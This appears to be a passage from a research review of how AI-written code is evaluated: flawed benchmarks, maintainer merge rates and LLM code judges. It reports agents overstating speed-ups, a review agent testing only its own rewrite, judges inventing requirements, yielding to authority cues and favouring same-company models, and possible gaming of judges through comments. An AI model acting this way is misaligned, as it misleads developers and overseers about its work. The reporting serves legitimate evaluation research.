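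Later scores complicate OpenAI's claim that the flawed tasks were extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the most capable model or person. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97% by 1 September 2026. That leaves 15 unsolved tasks, so the system must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Either many of the flaws were less serious than OpenAI thought, or the model had learned the missing details in training.

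OpenAI has evidence for the second explanation. All the frontier models it tested could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for, so passing its tests depends on knowing the reference solution. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 correctly identified the parameter as part of Django 4.1.

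OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Later in 2026 it audited SWE-Bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, which led to a count of 249 broken tasks (34.1%). The audit did not examine the other 445 tasks as closely.

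These counts include over-strict tests, weak tests, and task descriptions that omit requirements or point to the wrong behaviour. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements of its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

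### Tests that reward resemblance

Over-strict tests share the main weakness of similarity metrics in a narrower form. Suppose the description of the list task never gave the function's name, and a candidate copied the reference program but called the function `maximum`. BLEU would give it 0.93, since one token in 27 differs. A test that calls `largest` would give it 0. The test penalizes this one name more than BLEU does but ignores other differences in the text, so candidate B, which has the right name, would pass.

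Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how much such names matter in SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded project milestones and 35 published runs. In 25 of the milestones, a test needs a name or file path that the description doesn't state and an agent couldn't infer. Groups of code with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one. Harder code could explain part of the difference, so Ding also removed a single hidden name from the reference solution. The tests then no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases.

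Removing the affected tests hardly changed the ranking of agents on SWE-Milestone, but it did change scores within individual projects. The affected tests favoured agents that reproduced the names the original developers chose. Ding found few such problems in benchmarks whose authors had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests, but found them in a third or more of the tasks where the descriptions were release notes or LLM summaries. Benchmark authors can fix these faults by adding the missing name to the description, whereas a similarity metric penalizes an unusual solution however clear the description is.

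Tests taken from a project's history can depend on a function name that the task never states. On such tasks, a correlation between CodeBLEU scores and passing the tests would partly reflect whether the candidate used the developers' names. HumanEval avoids this problem because it gives the model the function's name and arguments.

### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

A patch can pass fair tests and still be unwelcome to a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept and have to maintain the code afterwards. People who rated short snippets in earlier studies mostly judged usefulness or ease of repair. In a study from March 2026, four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, without knowing who had written each patch. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and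 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Maintainers are not always consistent, so the researchers also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged (accepted into the main code). The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these, so the researchers divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this correction, merge rates were on average about 24 percentage points below test pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with about 35 points below without it. Even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

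The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a passing patch:

- It didn't fix the reported problem, or the fix had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.

Only the third is separate from correctness, since the other two are failures that the tests missed. As models improved, later Claude models more often failed on quality alone. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

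The agents had one attempt and could not revise their work after a review, whereas human contributors normally can, so the researchers do not claim that the results show a basic limit on what agents can do. The human patches had an advantage because they were finished versions that the projects had already accepted. But the maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

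The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches from 27 tasks that failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may arise because OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed, where over-strict tests are most likely to be found. A failing patch for a flawed task may also be wrong for other reasons. With only 27 tasks, the true share of tasks with a wrongly rejected patch could be as high as about 19%.

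Patch size is an unreliable sign of poor quality. In Goel and colleagues' study of 18 recent models, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer did on SWE-bench Verified. BLEU would penalize the additional lines, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which a reviewer may welcome.

Goel and colleagues checked whether the code in each patch was needed by removing one block at a time and rerunning the tests. On average, 88.7% of the agents' code blocks were necessary, compared with 86.4% of the developers'. A block that matters only in a case no test covers would be counted as unnecessary. Under a stricter check with extra inputs, the developers' share was 4.5 points higher than the agents'.

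Ordinary tests also rarely check security. Kadam reran thirteen current models on several benchmarks, including SusVibes, which tests code from real projects for function and security. Frontier agents wrote code that worked but was insecure on about four in ten SusVibes tasks. Across the models, security and maintainability improved with general capability, but the code's speed and memory use did not.

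### Merged and rejected patches on GitHub

Coding agents now open many pull requests (proposed changes) on public projects, so researchers can also see which ones maintainers accept. Most of this work uses AIDev, a collection of these pull requests from GitHub. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) counted 3,225 fixes by four agents, of which maintainers rejected 1,497 (46%).

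Fixes are often rejected for reasons other than the quality of the code. The study classified 306 of the rejected fixes by reason. According to *VeeReview* (2026), the most common of the 14 reasons was inactivity, at 17.3%, while failed automated checks accounted for only 6.9%. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites other work that found that duplicates are also a frequent cause and that maintainers merge larger changes less often.

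*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares merged and rejected patches among 1,262 changes in which agents tried to make a program faster. Maintainers merged 57% of the changes that had reached a decision and gave no reason for 61% of the rejections. The best predictors of a merge were the agent's track record in the project and the share of other agent pull requests that the project had merged before. The merge rate rose from about a third to 70% with the first, and from 33% to 84% with the second.

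The type of fix, its description, its tests and any reported measurements made no detectable difference to whether it was merged. The share of deleted lines did matter, even among fixes from the same project and the same agent. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones.

Qi and colleagues then ran some of the fixes to check the speed-ups. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 achieved the claimed speed-up, three improved speed by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The claims held up for only six of 23 rejected fixes. This suggests that maintainers filter out some bad fixes, but the two groups are hard to compare because the researchers selected them differently and tested the rejected ones in a small pilot with mostly artificial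 workloads.

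## Scoring code with neither a reference program nor tests

Good tests take work to write, and maintainers have little time to review patches. Reference-free methods need neither tests nor maintainer reviews. Most ask an LLM whether the code is right. Others train a smaller model to predict whether the code is right, or check whether a model can describe a program and then rebuild it from the description.

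### Prompted judges

ICE-Score is a single prompt that asks a model for a mark. Zhuo (2023), in *ICE-Score*, put it together from four parts:

1. The task, which is to rate a piece of code on one quality only, either usefulness or functional correctness.
2. The criteria for marks on a scale from 0 to 4.
3. The steps, which are to identify what the problem requires, check whether the code covers all of it, and assign a mark.
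4. The problem and the candidate, plus a reference program if there is one.

The usefulness criteria match those Evtikhiev and Sokolov gave their human raters. Zhuo ran the model with its randomness turned off and took one answer per program. The prompt needs no parser, so it also works on badly formatted code.

ICE-Score prompts a model for a score without having it analyze the code first. *CodeJudge* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) uses two prompts. The first instructs the model to list what the description requires, work through the candidate's logic and report every requirement the code misses. The second gives the model this report and instructs it to judge whether the code is correct.

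To get a graded score, Tong and Zhang give the model a list of eight common faults, sorted by severity. A missing import is negligible, a mishandled edge case is small, a logic error is major and a call to an undefined function is fatal. The more severe the faults the model finds, the lower the score. Candidate A, the near copy with the wrong operator, would have a major fault even though the repair takes one character. A missing import would barely lower the score, although the program might fail every test.

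Tong and Zhang compare the scores on a task from HumanEval, which is to sort the letters within each word of a sentence. The two judges saw no reference program:

| Candidate | Tests | BLEU | CodeBLEU | RUBY | ICE-Score (0 to 4) | CodeJudge (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out one step and crashes | fail | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Empty function | fail | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 2.0 | 0 |
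| Reference with one variable renamed | pass | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Correct, but written with loops | pass | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 3.0 | 1 |

BLEU and RUBY score the crashing program above the correct one with loops, and CodeBLEU doesn't distinguish between them. ICE-Score ranks both correct programs highest but gives the empty function the same score as the nearly finished one. CodeJudge scores all four correctly, though this is a single example from its own developers.

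The later paper *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) uses ICE-Score's direct question as one of several strategies and merges their results into one score.

### Models trained on test results

A judge can also learn from tested programs. In *CodeScore*, Dong, Ding and colleagues (2023) had models write more than 20 programs for a typical task from APPS, MBPP and HumanEval. They generated inputs of the right type and ran the reference program on them to get the expected outputs, building over 100 tests per task on average. They then ran every program on these tests and labelled it with the share of tests it passed and whether it ran without errors.

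CodeScore is a neural network that reads a candidate and predicts both labels. Training lowers this quantity:

```
loss = (predicted share - true share)^2 - ln(probability given to the right answer on "does it run?")
```

Candidate A passes two of the four tests for the list task and runs without errors. If the network predicts a pass rate of 0.9 and a 0.95 probability that the program runs, the loss is 0.16 + 0.05, or 0.21.

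CodeScore can score a candidate program using a reference program, the task description, or both. It is reference-free only when given the description alone. It needs tests for training but not for scoring, and any faults in those tests carry over into its predictions. About 0.1% of the programs in the APPS test set passed every test, so the APPS labels mostly measure how badly a program fails. When CodeScore is given a reference program, the candidate's resemblance to it can distort the score, as CodeScore's errors on the LoCaL pairs showed.

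*CODE-DITING* (2025) trains small judge models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on the reasoning of a large model. According to Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, these judges decide whether code does what its description asks, without a reference program or tests.

### Matching code to its description

Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025), in *MATCH*, turn the task description and the candidate into two vectors and use their cosine similarity, s, as the score. It lies between -1 and 1. The network learns from programs with known labels:

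```
correct program:  loss = 1 - s
wrong program:    loss = max(0, s - m)
```

Here m is a margin. With m = 0.5, a correct program at s = 0.8 has a loss of 0.2, a wrong program at 0.8 has a loss of 0.3, and a wrong program at 0.4 has a loss of zero. Training therefore moves correct programs towards their descriptions and moves wrong ones away until s is no more than m. If the labels are human ratings instead, the network learns to match the ratings.

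In the simpler version of MATCH, the code's vector doesn't depend on the description. In the other version, each vector depends on both the code and the description, so the network can relate a particular requirement to the parts of the code that address it.

Ghoummaid and colleagues criticize CodeScore for needing test results, but MATCH also needs labels, and to learn functional correctness it needs some way to find out which programs work. Comparing code with a description does not remove the problem of near copies either. Candidate A and the reference differ by one character, so the network has to learn to place them far apart.

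### Describing a program and writing it again

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) evaluates models without labels. A model describes existing code in English and then writes new code from that description, and a check determines whether the new code does the same as the original. On the list task, a model might describe the reference as "returns the largest item in a list" and rebuild it as `return max(xs)`. BLEU would give that program 0.12, but the round trip succeeds because the two programs behave the same.

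The check can run the original and regenerated programs on the same inputs, as computational accuracy does, although somebody still has to get the code running. The method scores a model rather than a single candidate. A failed round trip might come from a bad description or from bad code, and a model could make the code easy to regenerate by describing it line by line.

Allamanis and colleagues found that models' round-trip scores correlate strongly with their results on existing benchmarks. The method can start from any working code, so it also works for kinds of software that have no benchmark.

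### Early comparisons with CodeBLEU

Zhuo compared ICE-Score, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, with seven other metrics. The human ratings are those that Evtikhiev and Sokolov collected for CoNaLa. The test results concern Codex's solutions to HumanEval in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript. These are Spearman's correlations:

| Metric | Human ratings of usefulness | Passing tests, within each task | Passing tests, all tasks pooled |
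|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| RUBY | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| METEOR | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| ICE-Score, no reference | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| ICE-Score with a reference | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

ICE-Score clearly agrees better with the human ratings than the earlier metrics do. Its lead in agreement with test results is small and disappears when all the tasks are pooled, unless the judge is also given a reference program. In Python, the reference-free judge did worse than CodeBLEU even within tasks (0.28 against 0.32). A correlation of 0.34 is too weak to trust a verdict on one program, although Zhuo concluded that ICE-Score surpasses the earlier metrics.

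Tong and Zhang reported better results a year later with four different judge models. CodeJudge's yes-or-no answers were right 80.56% of the time on average, and 73.13% without a reference program. Even with the small model Llama 3 8B, CodeJudge did better than ICE-Score with GPT-3.5.

MATCH also did better on the programs Codex wrote for HumanEval. In Python, its best version's scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with passing the tests, compared with 0.31 for ICE-Score and 0.32 for CodeBLEU. In C++, the figures are 0.69, 0.49 and 0.16. MATCH has the advantage of being trained on labelled programs, while ICE-Score is only a prompt.

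Both sets of HumanEval results describe Codex's mistakes. Later models make fewer and subtler ones, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

### Choosing between two programs

*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) tests 26 judges on pairs of responses, one good and one bad. The judge has to choose one, so guessing scores 50%. Several judges barely did better, including Claude 3.5 and Prometheus 14B, a model trained specifically to judge, which both scored below 60%. Models that reason at length before answering did much better, and Qwen3 8B beat judges several times its size. Training these models further as judges didn't always help. Judging generated tests was harder than judging code, perhaps because a judge of tests sees only the problem statement.

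Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, tested small Qwen3 models as judges on this benchmark and broke the results down by difficulty. When asked directly, the judges chose correctly on 94.3% of the easy pairs and 75.0% of the medium pairs, but only 45.1% of the hard pairs, which is worse than guessing.

Aly and colleagues then replaced the direct question with MARCH, a published three-agent system. For each program, one agent assesses the code, another turns the assessment into a list of claims, and a third checks the claims without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The program with more accepted claims is judged better. Accuracy fell from 73.4% to 20.7% because the system rated most pairs as equal. In 76.6% of the comparisons it had asked the same questions about both programs, and the checker accepted 80.7% of all claims. When the system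 was set to skip comparisons with identical questions, it answered half of the pairs and was right on 36.9% of those.

In practice, a model judging code often has to accept or reject a single program, whereas asking it to pick the better of two programs assumes that one of them is good. For single programs, the false-rejection rate is the share of correct programs that the judge rejects, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that it accepts.

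### Rejecting correct programs

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured both rates on Python programs from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a set of classic algorithms with known bugs. Each task came with a correct program and a buggy one. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. A longer prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version if the answer was no. These are the false-rejection rates on HumanEval:

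| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 36% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 84% |

The correct programs here are the benchmark's own solutions, which would get a perfect score on any similarity metric. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o rejected nearly three quarters of them. It also accepted none of the buggy programs, compared with four out of 164 with the short prompt.

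Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for mistaken rejections by the main reason given. In 48.2% the reason was a supposed logic error, often without an input that would show it. In 14.1% it was a requirement that the description doesn't contain, in 13.2% a supposed boundary error such as `<` in place of `<=`, and in 11.7% a misreading of the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

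Farrag (November 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* and also checked the programs. The original test scripts for MBPP defined their checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded had passed. The 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 tasks, so one bad label could count several times. Over half of the distinct buggy MBPP programs didn't compile, mostly because of wrong indentation, which the prompt told judges to ignore.

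Each correction lowered the false-rejection rate:

| Judges and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five judges, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six judges, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six judges, labels checked with stronger tests, Java added | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six judges, labels also checked against the written requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

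The models, their settings and the way of accessing them all changed between the first two rows, so any of these could have caused the drop. The other drops come largely from the labels. Of the 424 "correct" programs that had passed the stronger tests, 79 had real defects, such as wrong results for very large numbers. Farrag found 39 of these by examining rejections, and in 29 of the 39, at least one judge had named the actual defect. The last row may be somewhat too low because the search for defects concentrated on programs that judges had rejected.

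The six judges accepted about 1% of the buggy programs with either prompt, but they differed much more on correct programs. With the verdict-only prompt and labels from the stronger tests, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of correct programs, Claude Haiku 5.5 10.8% and GPT-6 Luna 24.8%. Larger models were less strict. With the longer prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs and Haiku rejected 18.6%.

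The longer prompt also produces fixes, a benefit the error rates don't measure. When the judges rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their proposed fixes passed the task's tests, although only 85.1% did where the strongest tests were available. But fixes can also break working code, and 17.5% of those for programs labelled correct failed the tests or didn't run.

Giving the judges the results of running the examples in the description lowered false rejection by only 1.5 points. Farrag also tried a coding agent, GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's Codex tool, which could run code itself. It accepted none of the 157 buggy HumanEval programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18.2%). In 168 of the 171 reviews where the agent used commands, it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. It ran the original in only one.

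### Hardware code and the order of the answer

Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, found the same pattern in hardware design. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each pair has one specification, a correct module and a buggy one, and simulation confirmed every label. Most of the bugs are genuine mistakes by LLMs. Mahmud tested twelve judges, counting Claude Haiku 5.5 with and without extended thinking as two. These are seven of them:

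| Judge | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

The twelve judges wrongly rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, but all except Llama accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. Judges commonly rejected correct modules because they misapplied Verilog's rules, invented requirements about matters such as timing, or objected to legal features of the language.

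Real bugs were harder to spot than artificial ones. On 42 designs that had both kinds, the judges missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 single-edit mutants. Similarity metrics score LoCaL's mutants too highly because so little of the text changes. Judges seem to catch such small edits easily, but an LLM's own mistakes appear in code that looks right throughout.

Mahmud's default prompt asked for the verdict first and the reason afterwards. In 15 answers, the model gave a verdict and then argued for the opposite one. For example, Gemma 4 called a module correct and then explained that it computes XOR where the specification asks for its inverse, XNOR. Asking for a step-by-step check before the verdict raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing false rejections. Mahmud tested the two changes separately on three models. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points,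 and asking for a step-by-step check after the verdict slightly lowered it.

This fits Jin and Chen's finding that asking for explanations makes judges stricter, since they also asked for the verdict first. An explanation that follows a verdict can't improve it, and a request for a corrected version may lead a model to expect a fault. Asking the same model several times doesn't help much. When Mahmud took five answers per module from each of three commercial models, all five agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules, so a majority vote repeated the same mistakes.

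A judge can also reject buggy code for the wrong reason. Mahmud used other models to classify the explanations for all 1,309 buggy modules that the judges caught, and a person checked the explanations classified as false. About 94% of all the explanations described the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules but explained the defect in only 41%.

### What a rejection is worth

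How useful a judge is depends on how many of the candidates are correct. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.4 make a clean comparison because both accepted 3.5% of the buggy Verilog modules, but Haiku rejected 1.8% of the correct ones and GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9%. Suppose each judges 1,000 candidates and makes errors at these rates. If c is the share of correct candidates, R the false-rejection rate and A the false-acceptance rate, then

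```
share of rejections that are mistaken = c * R / (c * R + (1 - c) * (1 - A))
```

| Correct candidates | Judge | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs rejected | Mistaken rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 482 | 2% |
| 500 of 1,000 | GPT-5.4 | 145 | 482 | 23% |
| 900 of 1,000 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16 | 96 | 14% |
| 900 of 1,000 | GPT-5.4 | 261 | 96 | 73% |
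| 980 of 1,000 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17 | 19 | 47% |
| 980 of 1,000 | GPT-5.4 | 284 | 19 | 94% |

Benchmarks like Mahmud's contain equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, as in the first two rows. A strong code model's output on routine tasks is closer to the later rows. When 90% of the programs are correct, almost three out of four that GPT-5.4 rejects have nothing wrong with them. Its verdicts would be right only 74% of the time, while accepting every program would be right 90% of the time. GPT-5.4's verdicts are more accurate than accepting everything only if at least 23% of the programs are wrong. For Haiku, the threshold is about 2%.

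The same judge can still be a good filter. When 90% of the programs are correct, GPT-5.4 accepts about 643 of them, of which three or four are wrong, so the share of wrong programs falls from 10% to about 0.5%. This suits someone who can easily generate more attempts and doesn't mind throwing away good ones, but not a team that has to examine every rejection.

Farrag did a similar calculation for 100 programs, 10 of them buggy. At the lowest error rates, a verdict-only prompt catches 9.9 buggy programs and rejects 3.3 correct ones, so a quarter of its rejections are mistaken. With the labels from the stronger tests alone, almost half would be. The estimate depends on how carefully the labels were checked. It also depends on the kind of code. Haiku rejected 1.8% of the correct modules in Verilog and 10.8% of the programs labelled correct in Farrag's Python and Java tasks.

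### Comparing models with a judge

A researcher who scores models with a judge will report the share of programs it accepts. This is not the share that work:

```
accepted share = c * (1 - R) + (1 - c) * A
```

With GPT-5.4's error rates, a model that gets 90% of its tasks right would score 64%, and one that gets 80% right would score 58%. The ranking is still correct, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7. If R and A are known, solving the formula for c gives each model's true share of correct answers.

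Comparing two models by a judge's scores works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on both models' code. Suppose it rejects 35% of the better model's correct programs, because their style is unfamiliar, and 25% of the weaker model's. The better model then scores 59% and the weaker one 61%. Similarity metrics have the same problem when a model's style differs from that of the reference programs.

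These studies did not measure how false-rejection rates vary with the model that wrote the code. Mahmud found a related bias in models that judge explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both gave higher ratings to explanations written by models from the same company, Sonnet by as much as 9 points.

### Verdicts that follow appearance

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tests whether judges give the same verdict on programs that do the same thing but differ in superficial ways, such as names and comments. The programs are in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Such differences changed the verdicts of every judge, and larger models weren't reliably more robust. In one example, a judge identified a program as wrong but accepted the same code when it included a cue that suggested authority.

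CodeBLEU is also biased by surface features, but it always favours code that resembles the reference program, while a comment could push a judge's score up or down. A code model trained on a judge's scores could learn to write comments that raise them.

The wording of the judge's prompt also affects its accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) kept pairs of programs fixed and varied one cue at a time in the prompt, such as the order of the programs, remarks favouring one of them or irrelevant text. Cues that pointed to the better program raised accuracy, while cues that pointed to the worse one often lowered it substantially. When the task was judging generated tests, irrelevant text lowered a GPT judge's accuracy from 77.46% to 62.51%. Asking again with the two programs in reverse order reveals some of these effects.

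Two small Qwen judges were similarly sensitive to the cues, but one gave usable answers on only about 44% of the inputs because it often kept writing until it reached its length limit. The other, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, gave usable answers on about 99%. A study that drops missing answers would hide this difference.

### Problems that judges can't have seen

Judges may do well on public benchmarks partly because the tasks and solutions are in their training data. Mahmud warns of this for the Verilog tasks, and it applies at least as much to HumanEval. Amin and colleagues avoided the problem by using a programming contest whose problems weren't public until it began. Fifteen participants, who could use AI tools, made 517 attempts at 13 problems, and the contest system accepted or rejected each one.

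Four judges, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic, estimated the chance that the contest system would accept each attempt. Amin and colleagues measured how often an accepted attempt got a higher estimate than a rejected one, a measure on which random guessing would score 0.5. Gemini scored 0.77 and Claude 0.70, too close to say that one was better. Both results are far weaker than the 97% accuracy of the best judges on Verilog, although the contest problems and the participants' mistakes were very different from those in Verilog.

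The judges' estimates were coarse. At least one judge used only eight different values, so raising the threshold for acceptance would often change nothing. Combining all four judges did better than the average judge but worse than the best one. Giving the judges the full problem statement in the prompt instead of just its identifier had a larger effect, raising their scores by 0.13 to 0.30.

Amin and colleagues also put single defects into accepted programs and compared how the judges responded to these defects and to harmless edits. Claude did better than Gemini on this test (0.84 against 0.75). A judge can therefore be better at noticing planted bugs without being better at predicting which real attempts will fail, a difference that experiments using only planted bugs don't reveal.

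### Agreement with people

Tests can check a judge's verdict on correctness, but verdicts on readability or helpfulness can only be checked against human opinion. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* tests LLM judges on Java code readability, code summaries and commit messages. According to the paper, pooled ratings can make an evaluator look better than the raters.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers compare each rater with the median of the other raters, just as they compare the judge with the median of all the raters.

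Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On readability, Mistral Large reached 0.28 against the median of nine human raters, lower than the 0.40 the raters reached when each was compared with the median of the other eight. The raters reached only 0.23 with one another, but that figure compares individual ratings with each other rather than with a median.

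Grouping items by how much people disagree can also be misleading. Selecting items on which certain raters disagree lowers those raters' agreement, which makes anyone outside the group look better by comparison. On the summaries that divided the raters most, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median rating of how well the summary covered the code was 0.41 to 0.45, while the humans' agreement was close to 0. When the researchers put a human rater in the judge's place and used only the other two raters to pick out the disputed summaries, that person had a similar lead.

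The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 also fell short of the human baseline on both readability and commit messages. Over all the readability items, they scored between 0.17 and 0.19, below the older Mistral Large. Two systems that combine several judgments, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, matched people on readability, scoring 0.52 and 0.46, but fell well short of them on commit messages. Both ran on the small model GPT-5.4 mini.
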